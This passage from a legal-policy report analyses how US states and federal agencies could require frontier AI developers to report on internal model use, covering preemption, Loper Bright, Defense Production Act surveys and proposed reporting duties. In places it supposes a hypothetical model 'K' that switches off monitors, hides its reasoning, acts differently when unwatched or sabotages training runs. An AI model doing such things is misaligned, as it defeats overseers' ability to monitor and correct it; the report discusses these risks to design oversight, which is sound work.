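Companies can also argue under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), which lets a court strike down a law whose burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. The pork producers lost on this argument too, but the justices disagreed about why. Three thought judges could not weigh farmers' costs against moral concern for animals, and five thought the producers had plausibly alleged a substantial burden.

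An AI safety law might be easier to weigh, because its benefits are deaths and damage avoided. A duty to write summaries would do well in that comparison, since the summaries in the earlier invented example cost a company less than $2 million a year. A cap on the use of AI to design AI could cost far more, and its benefits would be harder to prove.

The pork case also leaves a gap, because it concerned goods on sale in California. A law on internal use can reach a model that nobody in the state can buy. The objection to California's reporting duty would depend on the developer's connection with the state:

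| Developer | Strength of the objection |
|---|---|
| Trains and uses K in San Francisco | Very weak, because the research takes place in California |
| Has its headquarters in California and runs K on servers in Texas | Weak, because staff in California direct the work |
| Does all its research in Texas and sells other models in California | Moderate, because K never reaches Californians but its developer does business with them |
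| Has no staff, servers or customers in California | Strong |

These are predictions, since no court has applied the pork decision to internal use. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all based in California, so strong challenges to that state's law should be rare. New York and Illinois are more exposed to such challenges because they will often be asking about research done in California.

Companies and their allies in Congress also complain of a patchwork of state rules. Davis Wright Tremaine set out the federal version of the argument, that New York's standards would in effect dictate how a developer manages its model globally. The argument is weak against the summaries, because the three states ask for nearly the same document. It is much stronger against a cap on AI research, because a developer normally trains one model for the whole country and could not easily follow a state's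 limit only in that state.

### The federal campaign against state AI laws

President Trump's Executive Order 14365 of December 2025 created a litigation task force and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a $42.5 billion federal broadband programme. Colorado's attorney general threatened to sue, and his counterparts in 22 states and the District of Columbia objected.

The task force has produced less law than its title suggests. In Colorado, xAI argued that the state's AI Act would apply to any system that affected a single resident, wherever the company built it, and might force developers to retrain models nationwide. The case was the best chance so far for a court to apply the pork decision to AI. But when the Justice Department joined in April 2026, it relied only on the Constitution's equal protection guarantee, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes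 in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's 'Algorithmic Discrimination' Law* (2026). Colorado then replaced the act, so no court ruled on either argument.

The department has since supported xAI against Minnesota's ban on AI tools that make fake nude images. In August, a federal judge was still considering whether to suspend the ban (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). The case concerns what people do with a product, so it will probably have little bearing on research inside a company.

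An executive order cannot repeal a state law, as the Electronic Privacy Information Center has argued throughout the year. Congress can displace state law without relying on the dormant Commerce Clause. For three years, the June discussion draft would have suspended state laws on how developers build models, while leaving states free to regulate how people use them. In MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*, one supporter warned that fifty different state laws would leave the country behind China. The AFL-CIO, the largest US federation of trade unions, opposed any limit on states' power to protect workers.

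The sponsors then split most of the draft into 11 narrower bills and turned its rules on catastrophic risk into the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in September that no part of the package had reached the House floor. The office of Lori Trahan, a Democratic sponsor, said at the time that the FRONTIER Act would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois.

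The FRONTIER Act's text is less clear. It would bar only "new substantive obligations" on matters such as risk transparency, and a state could argue that duties already in force are not new. Under Trahan's November proposal to let stricter state laws stand, somebody would have to decide which laws are stricter, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out. A state duty to report on internal use would easily count as stricter if the federal act had no equivalent. It would be harder to compare a confidential state summary with a public federal one.

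Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, which makes a broad ban on state laws less likely. State officials of both parties also oppose such a ban. In September, 26 attorneys general asked Congress to regulate AI without displacing state law, according to Crowell & Moring's *State AG News* (2026).

Even a broad ban on state statutes might leave companies exposed to state courts, because the FRONTIER Act would preserve laws that apply to everyone, such as ordinary rules on negligence. In November, advocacy groups sued five leading AI companies to halt further development, according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). An order granting that request could restrict research nationwide far more than any state's reporting duty.

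### What confidential written reports avoid

A written report avoids nearly all of the Fourth Amendment problem, because no official enters the laboratory or chooses which files to read. The *Patel* majority questioned only the duty to show guest records on demand, not the duty to keep them. In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the Supreme Court upheld rules that made banks report large cash transactions to the government.

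The drawback is that officials cannot check a report without using a stronger power. If a summary stated that K had never switched off a monitor, the state would need the logs to check this. A subpoena procedure with a right to object would let the state obtain them at little legal risk, and a duty to preserve the logs would help ensure that they still existed when the state asked for them.

Confidentiality does not resolve the geographic objection, because a state's demand for information about research in Texas has the same reach whether or not the state publishes the answer. Written reports cost developers less, which would matter if a court weighed burdens against benefits. New York and Illinois could lower the cost further by accepting a copy of the summary that a developer files in California.

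Confidentiality would not protect the state laws from Congress either, because states would have only a weak argument that a confidential filing isn't "risk transparency" under the FRONTIER Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists the bill's main duties as model documentation, risk frameworks, audits, incident reports and continuing assessments, and does not mention periodic summaries of internal use. If Congress displaced the state duties without adding one of its own, governments would lose the only regular reports on internal use that US law now requires.

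## Federal agency rules after the Supreme Court ended deference

If Congress displaced the state reporting duties without creating federal ones, a federal agency might try to restore them by issuing a rule under an existing law. A developer could argue that Congress never gave the agency that power. This objection can defeat even a useful, inexpensive rule that raises no concerns about secrets or speech. The Supreme Court has made such objections easier to raise since 2024.

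### How a court reads the statute

For 40 years, judges who found a statute unclear had to accept the agency's reasonable reading of it, even if they would have read it differently. Lawyers called this *Chevron* deference, after the 1984 case that established it. *Loper Bright* (2024) concerned a federal rule that made fishing companies pay for observers they had to carry on some voyages. The law let the agency require observers but did not clearly specify who should pay. The justices used the case to overrule *Chevron* by six votes to three. They held that the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 law that governs federal agencies, requires judges to decide legal questions for themselves.

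A judge now looks for the statute's single best meaning, fixed when Congress enacted it. The agency's reading can still persuade the judge, especially if the agency has held it consistently or if it rests on technical facts. The fishing dispute, over whether boats had to pay for the observers they carried, has a close parallel in AI, because Illinois makes developers pay for their own audits. A federal agency with power only to "require audits" could not count on a court to let it make developers pay for them.

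Under the ruling, agencies keep some freedom where the best reading of a statute is that Congress meant the agency to choose. The Regulatory Review's *The End of the Chevron Era* (2024) quotes the Court's main example, statutes that "expressly delegate" the power to give meaning to a particular term. *Loper in Practice in the Lower Courts* (Goodwin and Holm, 2026) lists two others: laws that tell an agency to fill in a programme's details, and laws with flexible words such as "appropriate". In such cases, a court checks that the agency stayed within its boundaries and gave sound reasons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations*.

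A general power to make rules is probably not enough to earn an agency deference, according to a panellist quoted in Thomson Reuters' *Loper Bright Has Not Yet Led to an Anti-Reg Tsunami*. The wording of a statute could therefore decide a dispute about internal use. If Congress regulated "extensive internal use" and let an agency make rules to carry out the law, a judge would decide what "extensive" meant. If Congress regulated "extensive internal use, as the Secretary defines it", the judge would ask only whether the Secretary's definition was reasonable.

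### Major questions after the tariff case

The major questions doctrine requires clear authorisation from Congress before an agency does something of great economic or political weight. The Court used it in 2022 against a climate rule for power plants and in 2023 against the cancellation of student loans. The doctrine's latest test was *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), about tariffs that President Trump had imposed under the emergency powers law used for US sanctions. The government had collected more than $200 billion from the tariffs by the time of the ruling. The law lets a president "regulate" imports in an emergency, but the Court held, six to three, that it does not authorise tariffs.

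Only three of the six justices in the majority in the Supreme Court's tariff case relied on the major questions doctrine, as King, Farah and Clark (2026) reported in *Supreme Court wields doctrine that killed Obama climate rule against Trump tariffs*. The other three, all Democratic appointees, thought an ordinary reading of the law was enough. Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court's Tariffs Ruling Answers Some Major Questions, Leaves Others Open* (2026) says the majority "fractured sharply" over the doctrine, and The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) considers the doctrine more tenuous since the ruling.

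That is a fair reading, but it does little to help agencies, because a company can now win without the doctrine by persuading a judge that the statute does not cover what the agency did. Chief Justice Roberts also rejected the government's argument that the doctrine does not apply to emergencies or foreign affairs, according to SCOTUSblog's *Supreme Court strikes down tariffs* (2026). Federal officials would want that exemption because they usually justify demands on AI developers on national security grounds.

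### Late lawsuits and broad grants of power

*Corner Post* (2024) gives companies more time to sue over federal rules. A North Dakota truck stop that opened in 2018 challenged a 2011 Federal Reserve rule on debit-card fees. The usual deadline for suing a federal agency is six years. The government counted the six years from the rule's publication, but the Court counted from the day the rule first injured the company suing. If an agency issued a rule on AI training in 2027 and a developer first grew large enough to fall under it in 2035, the developer could sue as late as 2041. Congress can prevent this by setting a shorter deadline in the statute, as it did in the Clean Air Act, which gives most challengers 60 days from publication.

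A developer could also challenge the statute itself under the nondelegation doctrine, which bars Congress from giving its lawmaking power to an agency without an "intelligible principle" to guide it. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), a conservative group used the doctrine to challenge charges on telephone companies that fund service in poor and rural areas. The Court rejected the challenge six to three because Congress had told the Federal Communications Commission what the money was for and had limited how much the agency could raise. The Court has not struck down a statute on this ground since 1935.

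An AI law that set a threshold, a purpose and a list of topics for reports would therefore be safe from a nondelegation challenge. A law that only told an agency to keep AI safe would be more vulnerable, though a court would probably read it narrowly rather than strike it down. *A New Age Dawns on First Street* (Mulvey and Pepson, 2026) observes that the Court has recently dealt with worries about delegation mainly through *Loper Bright* and the major questions doctrine. Mulvey and Pepson work for an advocacy group that opposes broad agency power, and Mulvey was a lawyer in *Loper Bright*, so they have no reason to play down the nondelegation doctrine.

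### The 2024 proposal for quarterly reports

The federal government has come close to adopting a reporting rule for AI developers once. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 told the Commerce Department to collect information from companies building powerful models. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent those companies a compulsory survey in January 2024. That September, it published a proposal in the Federal Register (2024) to make the reporting permanent.

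Either of two things would have triggered the duty:

- a training run of more than 10^26 operations, the threshold that California later adopted;
- a computing cluster with very fast links between its machines (over 300 gigabits a second) and a theoretical maximum of more than 10^20 operations a second. At full speed, such a cluster would reach the first threshold in under 12 days.

A company that had done either, or planned to within six months, would notify the bureau every quarter. The bureau would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. The questions had to cover:

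- current and planned training, and the security around it;
- who held the weights and how they protected them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws;
- other information about safety, reliability or risks to national security.

Training a model triggered the duty, so the rule would have covered the hypothetical model K even if no customer could buy it. None of the listed topics mentioned how staff used a model, but the last one was broad enough for the bureau to ask about it.

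The bureau expected the rule to cover at most 15 companies and to take them 5,000 hours a year in total. With 15 companies, that is 333 hours each, or about eight working weeks for one person. In the earlier hypothetical example, four quarterly summaries took 80 person-weeks, ten times as much. An agency has some incentive to underestimate the burden of its own rule, but even 80 person-weeks is small for companies of this size.

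The department relied on section 705 of the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that helps the government secure supplies for national defence. The section lets the president demand reports that are "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" to administer the act, and mentions studies of whether American industry can support defence. It also makes the answers confidential unless the president decides that withholding them would be contrary to national defence.

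### The case against the proposal and the case for it

Critics objected to the executive order before the department could finish the rule. Mehra (2025) made the fullest legal argument in *Executive Orders on AI*, written for the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University. She argued that the Defense Production Act exists to secure scarce goods. Presidents had used it for ventilators, vaccines and the Trans-Alaska pipeline. AI was not scarce, she argued, since the industry had taken in more than $214 billion in the year after Biden's order. She thought the reports would mainly help officials design future regulation, and that the concerns stated in the order about bias, disinformation and lost jobs had no clear link to defence.

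Mehra conceded that section 705 is broadly worded. She also thought a narrower order could survive if it addressed specific foreign threats and showed how each demand served a concrete defence need.

The department partly answered this in its defence. Makers of aircraft, missile launchers and cybersecurity software already use AI, and the department argued that it had to know which companies could build the most powerful models. It also wanted to know whether those models were reliable, whether an enemy could sabotage them, and whether hostile groups could use them to make weapons. The notice did not rely on bias or jobs, so Mehra's complaint about vague social harms applies much more to the order than to the proposed rule. Her point about scarcity is also weaker than it looks, because the government can study an industry's capabilities before there is a shortage.

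If the department had finished the rule and a developer sued today, the judge would start with the text. The phrase "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" is flexible wording of the kind that grants discretion under *Loper Bright*, so the government would begin with an advantage. But that discretion covers only the administration of the act, including studies of industry, and the judge would decide independently where it ends. The developer could argue that a study eventually finishes, whereas this duty would last as long as the company kept training large models. The government could reply that the section separately allows it to require reports and record-keeping.

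The government would probably win on questions about which models developers were training and how well they protected them. It would have more trouble with questions about how staff used a model kept in-house. A defence supplier cannot build a model into a missile if the developer never sells it, so the department would have to rely on a different link to national defence, such as the danger that a foreign power might steal the model.

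The developer would probably not win under the major questions doctrine. At an assumed $200 an hour, the rule would cost the industry $1 million a year, compared with more than $200 billion collected in tariffs. The rule would not have stopped anyone from training or using a model. Mehra suggested that delays and lost competitiveness might make the order economically significant, and that the number of state AI bills showed its political significance. The political argument has some force, but a judge who applied the doctrine to a reporting requirement on that basis would have to apply it to many ordinary surveys too.

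Mehra also expected courts to apply the doctrine less strictly to a president acting on foreign affairs, which would have helped the government. Roberts's opinion in the tariff case weakens that argument but does not defeat it, because only three justices endorsed his account of the doctrine, and Congress, not the president, holds the power to impose tariffs in peacetime.

No court considered any of this. President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, before the department had issued a final rule. The revocation ended the instruction to collect reports but did not change section 705, so a later president could give the instruction again if the section were still in force. Most of the act expires unless Congress renews it, and a renewal was due in 2025. Congress has let the act lapse before, in 1990, so the first President Bush had to imitate parts of it by executive order during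 the Gulf War.

### What federal agencies can do about a model that is never sold

Most federal consumer and product law needs a sale, a customer or a misleading claim. A few powers reach further.

| Agency | Power | What it could do about K |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department | Reports under section 705, while it remains in force | Ask about training, security and tests if the questions serve national defence |
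| Commerce Department | Export licences | Control who sees K's weights or source code, and perhaps who uses K |
| Federal Trade Commission | Orders to file special reports | Study named companies without suspecting a violation |
| Federal Trade Commission | Ban on unfair or deceptive practices | Very little, unless K injures consumers or the developer misleads them |
| Securities and Exchange Commission | Disclosure to investors | Require a listed company to disclose risks that matter to its shareholders |
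| Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Voluntary agreements | Test K if the developer agrees |

The Federal Trade Commission can order companies to file special reports. In January 2024 it used this power to question OpenAI, Anthropic and three other companies about AI investments and partnerships. It could ask the same companies how they use their unreleased models, and the law protects trade secrets in the answers. But the power suits occasional studies better than permanent reporting, and it does not let the commission order a company to change what it does.

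Export control is the only power in the table that can keep people away from a model before it harms anyone, as it did with Anthropic's foreign staff in June 2026. It is also the hardest to challenge with *Loper Bright*, because Congress exempted most decisions under the 2018 export law from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law that *Loper Bright* interprets. A company can still argue that officials exceeded the export law or violated the Constitution, but its position is weaker. The federal government therefore has firmer authority to bar a Canadian engineer from using K than to ask whether K has sabotaged any code.

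No federal agency has clear authority to cap or approve a company's internal use of AI for safety reasons.

### An old statute compared with a new one

Suppose Congress passed a law with this clause: "A large developer shall report each quarter on its extensive internal use of frontier models, as the Secretary defines that term by rule, so that the Secretary can assess catastrophic risk." The table compares what an agency could do under that clause with what it could do under the Defense Production Act. The entries are predictions, not court holdings.

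| Agency action | Under the Defense Production Act | Under the new clause |
|---|---|---|
| Require quarterly reports on training and security | Probably lawful | Lawful |
| Require quarterly reports on internal use | Doubtful unless the agency shows a link to defence | Lawful |
| Define "extensive" | A court would give the agency little or no weight, because the word is not in the act | The court would accept a reasonable definition |
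| Cap the use of AI to design AI | Almost certainly unlawful | Unlawful, because the clause authorises only reports |

A new statute that mentions AI does not give an agency unlimited power to regulate it. A cap on AI research could cost billions of dollars, so a court would probably apply the major questions doctrine and require Congress to have authorised the cap in plain words.

Even with the new clause, the agency would still have to give reasons for its definition and respond to serious comments, and a developer could still bring the speech and takings arguments. Congress would also have to leave the agency room to update the law. A judge reads a statute's words as people understood them at enactment, so a threshold of 10^26 operations written into the text would stay there after it stopped identifying the most dangerous models. Biden's order told the department to update its technical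 conditions regularly. Congress could grant the same power expressly, with a limit on how far the agency may lower the threshold without new legislation.

Developers have a reasonable interest in limiting an agency's power to redefine a law's terms. If an agency can redefine both "extensive" and "large developer", a reporting requirement that covers 15 companies could grow to cover 500. The cost would fall on small firms, which had little reason to lobby when the law passed.

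### How often agencies have lost since 2024

Before *Loper Bright*, agencies usually won in federal appeal courts. *Chevron in the Circuit Courts* (Barnett and Walker, 2017) examined 1,558 agency interpretations that those courts reviewed between 2003 and 2013. The courts upheld 71% of them, and the rate was nearly 25 percentage points higher when judges applied *Chevron* than when they did not.

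*The Impact of Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (Craig, 2025) covers the first six months after the change. Courts blocked, suspended or sent back the rule in 31 of 37 decisions (84%) on direct challenges to new rules, but they upheld agency orders, such as permits and enforcement decisions, in 54 of 76 cases (71%). The 84% figure is a weak guide to how a new AI rule would fare, because several decisions could concern the same rule, some only suspended a rule while a case continued, and Craig thought that many of the rules would have been vulnerable even without the change.

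Goodwin and Holm looked at 91 lower-court decisions from the first 14 months after the ruling. Agencies won 57% of them, but the rate depended heavily on how the judge described the statute.

| How the court resolved the question | Cases | Agency wins |
|---|---|---|
| An earlier ruling under *Chevron* had settled it | 5 | 5 (100%) |
| The statute was clear | 19 | 4 (21%) |
| The statute gave the agency discretion | 18 | 16 (89%) |
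| The court chose the best reading itself | 49 | 27 (55%) |
| All cases | 91 | 52 (57%) |

(The study prints the rate for clear statutes as 19%, apparently by mistake.)

The 89% figure supports the advice that Congress should delegate expressly, but it comes from only 18 cases. Judges who already think the agency is right may also be more inclined to find that the statute gave it discretion. If so, the statute's wording explains less of the result than it appears to in the table.

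Both sides accept the overall figure but disagree about whether it is good news. Goodwin and Holm work for the Center for Progressive Reform, which favours regulation, and Goodwin has called the decision "anti-democratic". Mulvey replied in Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *De Novo Review Is Working* (2026) that a lower win rate shows judges correcting agencies that exceeded their powers. Justice Department lawyers play down the change, and they have a reason to, since their job is to defend agencies. One told the panel covered by Thomson Reuters that win rates were "pretty consistent", and another said that appeal courts had mostly upheld agencies, as Lucero (2026) reported in *Courts Back Agencies Despite Loper Bright Ruling, DOJ Says*.

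*Deference Realities* (2026), a study of about 500,000 published decisions, warns that win rates are a poor measure of a legal change. If agencies respond to *Loper Bright* by dropping their riskiest rules, they may win as often as before even though the decision has stopped many rules from being written. A proposal to collect reports on AI developers' internal use of their models could be one of those rules, and its absence would not show up in win rates.

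### Why the objection is weaker against state agencies

*Loper Bright* interprets the federal Administrative Procedure Act, which does not bind state agencies. Craig found that state courts kept their own standards of review for state law. Hawaii's Supreme Court strongly criticised the decision, while courts in states that had already abandoned deference tended to approve of it. A developer that thinks a state agency has misread a state law must usually go to state court, because the Constitution generally prevents federal judges from ordering state officials to obey state law.

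California courts review agency rules under *Yamaha Corp. of America v. State Board of Equalization* (1998). If the legislature has given an agency power to make law, a court asks only whether the rule falls within that power and is reasonably necessary to carry out the statute. If the agency is interpreting a statute, the court decides the meaning itself and weighs the agency's view according to its expertise and consistency. This is fairly close to *Loper Bright*, so a developer challenging a rule in California would not face a much more deferential court.

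The objection is weak in California for a different reason. Officials there make few of the decisions. The Legislature wrote the duty to file summaries, the revenue threshold and the penalties into SB 53, so a developer cannot complain that an agency invented them. The Office of Emergency Services mainly receives documents. The Department of Technology can recommend new definitions of terms such as "frontier developer", but only the Legislature can adopt them. The drawback is that no official can settle what "extensively" means, so developers may have to wait for a court to interpret it in a penalty case.

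New York's amended RAISE Act lets the new office in the Department of Financial Services write rules to carry out the law. Those rules could clarify terms that California leaves vague, though developers could challenge them in court. New York courts defer to an agency if the question depends on its specialised knowledge, but not if the question is only what the law's words mean. The department has long experience with banks and insurers and very little with AI, so a judge might give its technical views less weight than usual until the office has hired experts.

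New York also has its own version of the major questions doctrine. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), the state's highest court struck down smoking restrictions that a health council had based on a broad old statute, after legislators had repeatedly failed to agree on a smoking bill. In 2014 the court used the same reasoning to strike down New York City's limit on the size of sugary drinks. Under that reasoning, courts would almost certainly uphold a rule about the form and contents of the internal-use summary, but would probably strike down a rule that capped what internal models may do, because the legislature chose a law about disclosure.

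Developers also have less time to sue in New York, where they must bring most challenges to a state agency's action within four months. A company founded years after a rule was issued would therefore find it much harder to challenge that rule than it would in federal court after *Corner Post*.

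## Narrower duties tested against each objection

A legislature that writes a duty itself avoids most disputes over agency power, but it still has to decide how much to demand. Six choices matter most.

| Choice | Narrower version | Wider version | Objection that narrowing mainly weakens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Companies that spend heavily on frontier AI | Anyone who trains or adapts a large model | Burden on small firms |
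| What triggers the duty | A fixed date or a listed event | Any significant change | Vagueness |
| Subject | Safety procedures and results | Training methods as well | Trade secrets |
| Form | A summary | Test records, transcripts or weights | Theft |
| Effect on work | The company reports while work continues | The company waits for permission | Delay |
| Penalty | A modest fine, with an exception for honest mistakes | A large fine for any error | Fear of liability |

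### Covering companies or models

Most proposals for regulating frontier AI decide who must comply by a model's training compute, the number of operations used to train it. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that lawmakers should base that decision mainly on the company instead. Its sample clause covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Dean Ball is a policy analyst who doubts most AI regulation and was the main staff writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan.

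Training compute has become a poor guide to what a model can do. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024 that works through a problem before answering, outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the usual threshold of 10^26 operations. The threshold is also hard to apply, because lawyers must decide whether to count the computing power a developer used to generate artificial training data, restart a failed run or try a technique that did not work. If a legislature based coverage on dangerous abilities instead, a company could stay outside the law by not looking for them.

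Regulating companies rather than individual models suits internal use particularly well. A developer would report at fixed intervals on whatever it was training, storing or running, so nobody would have to decide when a retrained model counts as new. The law could also require the company to explain how it screens staff and protects unpublished methods, since these practices are not properties of any model.

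The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups made the opposite complaint about SB 53. According to the Assembly's floor analysis, *SB 53* (2025), they wanted the law's coverage to depend on a model's risk instead of its developer's size, and cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as a small firm with an influential model. An expert group that the governor had convened gave a similar warning. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that their approach would miss dangerous models behind the frontier if such models became common. That gap matters less for internal use than for released models, because strangers can misuse a released model, while a small company usually has fewer chips that a model could misuse.

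SB 53 uses both kinds of test, but revenue is an odd measure of internal use. A developer that kept its best models in-house and sold nothing could spend billions without reaching the $500 million revenue threshold. A spending test would cover it. The company might try to split its spending among subsidiaries, but banking and labour law already let officials treat closely connected firms as one. This would also be easy to spot, because so few companies work at the frontier.

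### Two proposals for what to report

Under SB 53, developers decide almost everything about the content of their summaries. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, propose a single standard that would satisfy the California, New York and European rules.

The standard covers two dangers: a model may do harm on its own initiative, or an employee may misuse, steal or alter it. For each, the developer examines means, motive and opportunity. For the hypothetical model K acting alone, evidence of means would include its scores on AI research tests and whether it can hide its reasoning. Its behaviour when it appears to be unwatched would be evidence of motive, and its permissions and the monitor's failure rate would be evidence of opportunity. For employees, the developer would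 report how much more K helps with weapons than public models do, how it vets staff, and how many people can reach the weights or a version that does not refuse requests.

The developer uses this evidence to argue that internal use adds little risk beyond what public AI systems already pose. Delaney and colleagues expect that arguments based on a model's inability to do harm will be the first to fail, because models keep improving.

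The narrower duty covers only systems riskier than anything the company has released. A system qualifies if it is more capable, has fewer safeguards, or comes from a training method that makes its aims harder to check. The company must update its report every three months, or within 14 days if a change undermines its previous argument for safety. Fixing a bug or adding one tool does not normally count as such a change.

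The 14-day deadline could matter a great deal. Anthropic was using an early version of its Mythos Preview model internally on 24 February 2026 and announced the model six weeks later, on 7 April. A company that filed only quarterly could have used such a model for those six weeks without reporting it. Under the proposed standard, if the company's earlier safety argument had stopped holding on the first day, it would have had to report by 10 March.

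The standard is much broader in the detail it recommends disclosing. It recommends a technical annex with the prompts and scoring criteria for every evaluation, which would include the parts of the sabotage test that K's developer most wants to protect. Information about staff vetting and access controls would go in a separate confidential annex, because a malicious employee could exploit it.

Charnock and colleagues, whose paper lists what developers should disclose about internal deployments, ask for less sensitive material. They group possible disclosures into capabilities, usage, safeguards and governance, then give priority to four questions:

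- Which worrying behaviours does the developer watch for, and how will it respond to them?
- Broadly, how do its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public models?
- Which safeguards apply to internal models?
- What share of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how?

A developer could answer all of these questions without describing a training method. The share of changes that a person reviews may be the most useful answer, because officials can use it to spot a problem before anything goes wrong. If the share fell from 90% to 40% in a year, they would know that people were overseeing less of how the company builds its models. A rival who saw the figure would learn little.

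The paper recommends reporting every 90 days or after a significant change, whichever comes first. It acknowledges that frequent changes could lead companies to rush their reports. It does not estimate costs, but says most of the work will probably come at the start, when a developer has to list its internal models.

### How legislators narrowed SB 53

California's amendments of September 2025 show what legislators gave up to pass a law. Besides dropping the audit and making the internal-use summaries confidential, they:

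- raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million;
- limited some kinds of reportable incident to events that actually cause harm;
- excused reasonable, good-faith statements that turn out to be false or misleading;
- cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million;
- removed contractors from the law's whistleblower protections;
- excluded risks from information that a model gives in much the same form as a public source.

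The state probably gives up the least by granting the good-faith exception. Suppose K's developer reports that sabotage is very unlikely, and K then sabotages a training run. The exception protects the company only if its view was honest and reasonable given the evidence it had. Without it, the company's lawyers would have a strong reason to keep every statement vague.

The lower penalty is harder to defend, because the exception already protects companies that make honest mistakes in their statements. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.005% of that revenue. The trade groups still called the fine excessive for a paperwork error and asked for at least 60 days to correct violations. A correction period seems fair for a company that files a late or incomplete form, but not for one that conceals an incident.

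The harm requirement excludes near misses, which are some of the most useful incidents for officials to hear about because they can still act on them. A report that arrives after people have died can only help prevent the next disaster. Removing contractors from the whistleblower protections also deprived the state of a source of information, and it probably did little to protect secrets, since confidentiality agreements and trade secrets law can bind contractors anyway.

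### A narrow duty in plain words

A legislature could combine the more useful parts of these proposals in a duty like this:

1. A company that spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development last year must report to the state on its riskiest internal model.
2. It must report every three months. It must also report within 14 days if it lets the model edit training code or start training runs without approval, or if the model crosses a risk threshold in the company's published framework.
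3. The report must state what work the model does, what it can do without human approval, how many people can use it without its usual refusals, and what share of changes to the training process an expert reviews. It must also give the results of safeguard tests and describe any occasion when the model got around a safeguard. If the company has not tested a safeguard, it must explain why.
4. The company need not describe its training methods or give an overall opinion about risk.
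5. The company must keep its test records for two years. The state may request particular records to check a statement, and the company may object before a judge.
6. Officials must keep the report confidential and delete it after two years. They may not use it, or pass it on, for decisions about exports, contracts or licences.
7. A company that fails to report or makes a false statement faces a fine of up to $10 million, but not for an honest and reasonable mistake.

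In the table, "answered" means that little of the objection remains, and "untouched" means that it is as strong as before. The entries are judgements, since no court has considered such a duty.

| Objection | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of trade secrets | Reduced | The report omits training methods, but officials may need part of a test method to understand the result |
| Taking of property | Answered | The state publishes nothing, so only a leak could destroy a secret |
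| Theft from the state | Reduced | Officials hold a few pages and no weights, but a thief could still learn about weak safeguards |
| Delay to research | Answered | Work continues while the company writes |
| Reluctance to test | Reduced | The company must explain a missing test, but a bad result will still bring questions |
| Vague terms | Reduced | Companies can check their spending and the listed permissions, but "riskiest" needs judgement |
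| Compelled speech | Reduced | The company gives facts and no overall opinion, though it could dispute which statements are facts |
| Punishment of critics | Reduced | Officials may not use the report for other decisions, but a breach would be hard to prove |
| Unreasonable searches | Answered | No official enters the building, and the company can object before it hands over records |
| Reach into other states | Reduced | The cost is low, but the state may still be asking about research done elsewhere |
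| Displacement by Congress | Untouched | Congress can override a modest state duty as easily as a strict one |
| Agency without authority | Answered | The legislature sets the terms itself |

### A duty to get approval first

A stricter law might bar a covered company from using a new or substantially changed model for AI research until the state approved it. The company would submit the same report, its test records and a written argument that the use was safe. Officials would apply published criteria and decide within 30 days. If they missed the deadline, the company could go ahead. If they refused, it could appeal to a court.

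| Objection | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of trade secrets | Reduced | Confidentiality still applies, but officials need full test records to defend a decision |
| Taking of property | Reduced | Secrets stay confidential, but a long refusal could leave a company unable to use a model it paid for |
| Theft from the state | Reduced | Officials could read records at the company's offices, but they would need many more of them |
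| Delay to research | Untouched | The company cannot start until officials answer or 30 days pass |
| Reluctance to test | Reduced | The company must test to get approval, but has a reason to choose easy tests |
| Vague terms | Untouched | Somebody must decide when a retrained model has changed "substantially" |
| Compelled speech | Reduced | Running a model is mostly conduct, but a written argument for safety is opinion |
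| Punishment of critics | Reduced | Criteria and appeals restrain officials, but a refusal does damage before a judge can reverse it |
| Unreasonable searches | Answered | The law can make inspection a condition of approval |
| Reach into other states | Untouched | One state's refusal could stop research in another |
| Displacement by Congress | Untouched | Congress can override this duty too |
| Agency without authority | Answered | The legislature grants the power in plain words |

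Even with the deadline, a company that made six substantial changes a year could spend up to 180 days waiting for approval. It could keep using the older model in the meantime, but it would go without the added usefulness that was its reason for building the new one. The approval duty also requires officials to decide what counts as a new model, a problem that company-based coverage avoids.

The published criteria may be the hardest part to write. In June 2026 Ball, who by then worked at OpenAI, argued in his newsletter Hyperdimensional (*What Should Be Done*) that the federal early-access scheme had become compulsory in practice and that nobody, including the administration, knew how a company could satisfy it. Officials with no standard to apply would therefore always refuse a general release. He blamed this partly on a lack of technical staff. A state office would probably have the same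 difficulty, and an automatic approval after 30 days would then let models through without a real review.

Ball's other arguments concern release. He wrote that developers recover much of a model's cost in the few months after its public release, so each week of delay is expensive. Requiring approval before internal use would hurt developers less directly, by slowing the research that leads to a product. He also feared a future in which only a few powerful groups can use the best models. That is a reason to worry about limits on release, which leave a company's own staff among the few users, but it is hardly a reason to leave internal use unregulated.

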